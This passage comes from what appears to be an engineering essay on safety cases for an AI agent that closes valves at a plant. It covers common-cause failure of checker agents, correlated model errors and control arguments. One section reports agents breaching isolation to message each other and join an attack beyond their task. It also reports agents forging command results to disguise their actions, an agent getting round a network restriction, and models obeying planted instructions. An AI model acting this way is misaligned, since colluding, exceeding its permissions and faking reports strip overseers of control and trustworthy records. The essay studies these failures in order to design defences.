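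The trials also measure only what the agent does when there is a leak. An agent that watches the sensors continuously could close a valve when nothing is wrong. If it checked them once a minute, it would make 525,600 checks a year, and one mistake in every 100,000 checks would cut off a healthy pipe about five times a year. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once a year, the owner would need three years of simulated quiet running without a mistake. A hundred copies could complete that in eleven days, given realistic and varied sensor data. Letting the alarm start the agent is simpler, but the trials would then have to include false alarms.

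### A second agent as checker

Suppose the agent fails on one leak in ten, and the owner adds a second agent that chooses a valve separately. Conventional software closes the valve only if both agents choose the same one, and otherwise calls the operator. If the two agents' failures were independent, both would fail on one leak in a hundred.

But copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. Engineers call the failure of several elements for one shared reason a common-cause failure. The usual way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which splits each element's failure rate p into a shared part βp, which makes both fail at once, and a separate part (1 − β)p. The chance that both fail is then approximately

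βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.1 and 30% of failures shared, the probability that both agents fail is 0.03 + 0.07², or about 0.035, which is three and a half times the rate for independent agents.

| Share of failures in common | Both fail, if each fails 1 in 10 | Both fail, if each fails 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.0011 |
| 30% | 0.035 | 0.0030 |
| 95% | 0.095 | 0.0095 |

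Shared failures matter more as the agents improve. When each agent fails one time in 100 and 30% of failures are shared, the pair fails thirty times as often as two independent agents would. A checker that shares 30% of its failures with the agent it checks can't reduce the failure rate by more than a factor of about 3.3, however good both are. The plant needs a rate of one in 1,000, so the pair would meet it only if each agent already failed no more than about one time in 300.

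Measuring the shared part takes many trials, because the owner has to see both agents fail on the same leak. In 299 trials with β = 0.3, two agents that each fail one time in ten would fail together about ten times, but two that each fail one time in 100 would do so only about once, which is too few to estimate β. An owner whose agents rarely fail would do better to test the pair as a single system and apply the trial counts to the pair.

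The checker also adds to the operator's work. At these rates, if 30% of failures are shared, exactly one agent would be wrong in about one leak in eight. The operator would then have to choose between two valves in the remainder of the ten minutes.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a study by independent researchers, gives the most direct measurement of how often agents fail together. It ran two copies of a small Mistral model on 6,000 tasks, with the first handing its work to the second, and scored the results by fixed rules. The copies failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a shared part of about 95%. A checker that shared this many failures with the first agent would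 reduce the plant's failure rate only from 0.1 to 0.095.

Some of this overlap could come from the handover, since a bad result from the first copy spoils the second copy's input. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar overlap between copies that never saw each other's work. Replacing one copy with a different company's model helped only a little: of the tasks that at least one model failed, both failed 79%, compared with 90% for two copies. The tasks were hard and the failure rates high, so the overlap could be quite different for agents that rarely fail.

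*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, which covered 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. In the second, which covered 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

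It would be a mistake to put the 60% into the beta-factor model, because the beta factor describes how often both agents are wrong, while Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If two agents failed independently, and so both failed only one time in a hundred, their shared part would be zero even if they chose the same wrong valve in 60% of those cases. If they always failed on the same leaks but chose different valves, their shared part would be 100% and their agreement zero.

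Both quantities matter for the plant. If the agents are both wrong on 3.5% of leaks and choose the same valve in 60% of those cases, the comparing software will close a wrong valve in about 2.1% of leaks. In the other 1.4%, it will detect the disagreement and call the operator. However, the 60% comes from questions with three wrong options, while the plant has eleven wrong valves, some much easier to mistake for the right one than others.

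Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The correction they built on, called error consistency, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

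where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. This is close to what the plant wants. Two agents that each fail one time in ten with β = 0.3 would score about 0.28. Goel and colleagues extended the measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, which makes it harder to convert into a beta factor. Among 130 models, they found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes.

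They also studied models that judge other models' answers, a common form of checker. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model's answers 71% correct and a Llama model's 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. At the plant, a checker that approves or rejects the first agent's choice would probably be too lenient if the two models were similar. It is safer to have the checker choose a valve without seeing the first agent's choice.

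Both of these 2025 studies used multiple-choice questions and models that developers have since replaced. Newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the voting software could not identify which one.

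In the chemicals test, Tunctürk and colleagues also found that a vote of three models protected against the weakest model's errors but did not clearly beat the best model. The vote failed once in 90 runs, when a connection error had removed one model and one of the remaining two left out a hazard. The plant's comparison software needs a rule for this situation, and engineers should test that rule as carefully as they test the agents.

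The best checker may be a conventional program rather than a language model. It could compare the flow at each end of the chosen pipe and block the command to close the valve if the readings match. It would share little with the agent except the sensors, and engineers could write its requirements in full. The automatic valve is another protection of this kind, as long as the agent can't change its settings.

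### When agents can reach each other

The beta-factor model covers agents that fail for the same reason, but not agents that influence one another, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software service, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

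These figures can't supply a beta factor, because the agents were in contact and each one's decision affected the others. They also don't show that copies of a model always act alike. Most of the agents never used the message board, and those that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary of the same name that an internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

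The incident does show that two agents designed to be separate may not stay separate. At the plant, an agent and its checker might both write to the same alarm log, where one could leave text for the other to read. Engineers would have to find every place that both can write to, and close it or monitor it.

The checker also needs its own connection to the sensors. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it studied contained false command results that agents had produced while testing ways to disguise their actions. These were all small tests, but a checker that relied on the first agent's record of the flow readings could be misled in the same way.

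### The dispute over safety cases for general-purpose models

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in a 2023 paper that engineers can assess an AI system's safety only for a stated operating domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The idea comes from automated driving, where a maker might limit a car to certain roads, speeds and weather. A general-purpose model has no such domain, and she concluded that it has too many possible uses, and so too many possible hazards, for anyone to evaluate its safety as a whole. The operational profile leads to the same conclusion, since nobody can add up failure rates over an endless list of demands.

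Other researchers think that safety cases for the most capable models are feasible. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument for them:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe
- control measures would prevent one
- the model can be trusted although it is capable of causing one
- credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe

The UK AI Security Institute has since worked with outside researchers on templates and sketches of such cases, including one based on a model's inability to help much with cyberattacks and another based on control measures.

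OpenAI's position is less explicit. After an agent got around a network restriction during training in September 2026, the company paused training of its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. This condition assumes a developer can know enough about such a model to proceed safely, but a company's confidence isn't yet an argument that outsiders can check.

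The two sides are partly answering different questions. Clymer and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes, and showing that a model can't cause one doesn't require listing its uses. The plant's owner needs the agent to do a particular job properly, and a model that can operate valves can close the wrong one. The owner therefore can't argue from inability unless conventional software removes the agent's dangerous abilities. An argument from trustworthiness would have to rest on trials, with all their limits, and relying on AI advisers brings back the problem of shared mistakes.

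The two positions are close on the remaining point, control. The plant owner can state an operating domain for the system built around a model, with one kind of alarm, twelve valves and a ten-minute limit, even though the developer can't state one for a model that it sells to everyone. This answer is weaker because the agent reads text. In the tests with added hazards, models followed instructions planted in their surroundings in 11.1% of the runs that contained them. A maintenance note could therefore take the agent outside its domain even when every sensor reading is normal, so the domain has to specify what the agent may read as well as what it may do.

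The table applies the two positions to functions at the plant.

| Function | If assurance needs a stated domain | If a control argument is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Close one of twelve valves after a leak alarm | allowed, with credit based on trials in that domain | allowed, because software limits the commands |
| Respond to any alarm in the plant | not allowed, since nobody can list the situations | allowed if no permitted command could cause a serious accident |
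| Answer questions, with no access to equipment | allowed only for a stated list of subjects | allowed, if operators check answers before acting on them |
| Change alarm thresholds or the automatic valve's settings | not allowed, because the settings define the domain | not allowed, because the argument depends on those protections |

They disagree most about responding to any alarm, which is where a general-purpose agent would be most useful. A control argument might justify letting the agent respond, but it gives no reason to expect the response to succeed. The safety case could then give the agent's responses no credit, so the other protections would have to meet the target without them. Plants already give no credit for much of an operator's improvisation, because nobody quantifies it.

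An owner who wanted to use the control argument could adapt the NRC reviewers' test of how much the risk rises if the operator always fails. For an agent, the owner should instead assume that it sends the most harmful command the software permits, at the worst possible moment. If one of the twelve valves feeds a pump that cools something more critical, closing that valve might do more damage than the leak. The owner would then have to take it off the agent's list and leave it for an operator to close.
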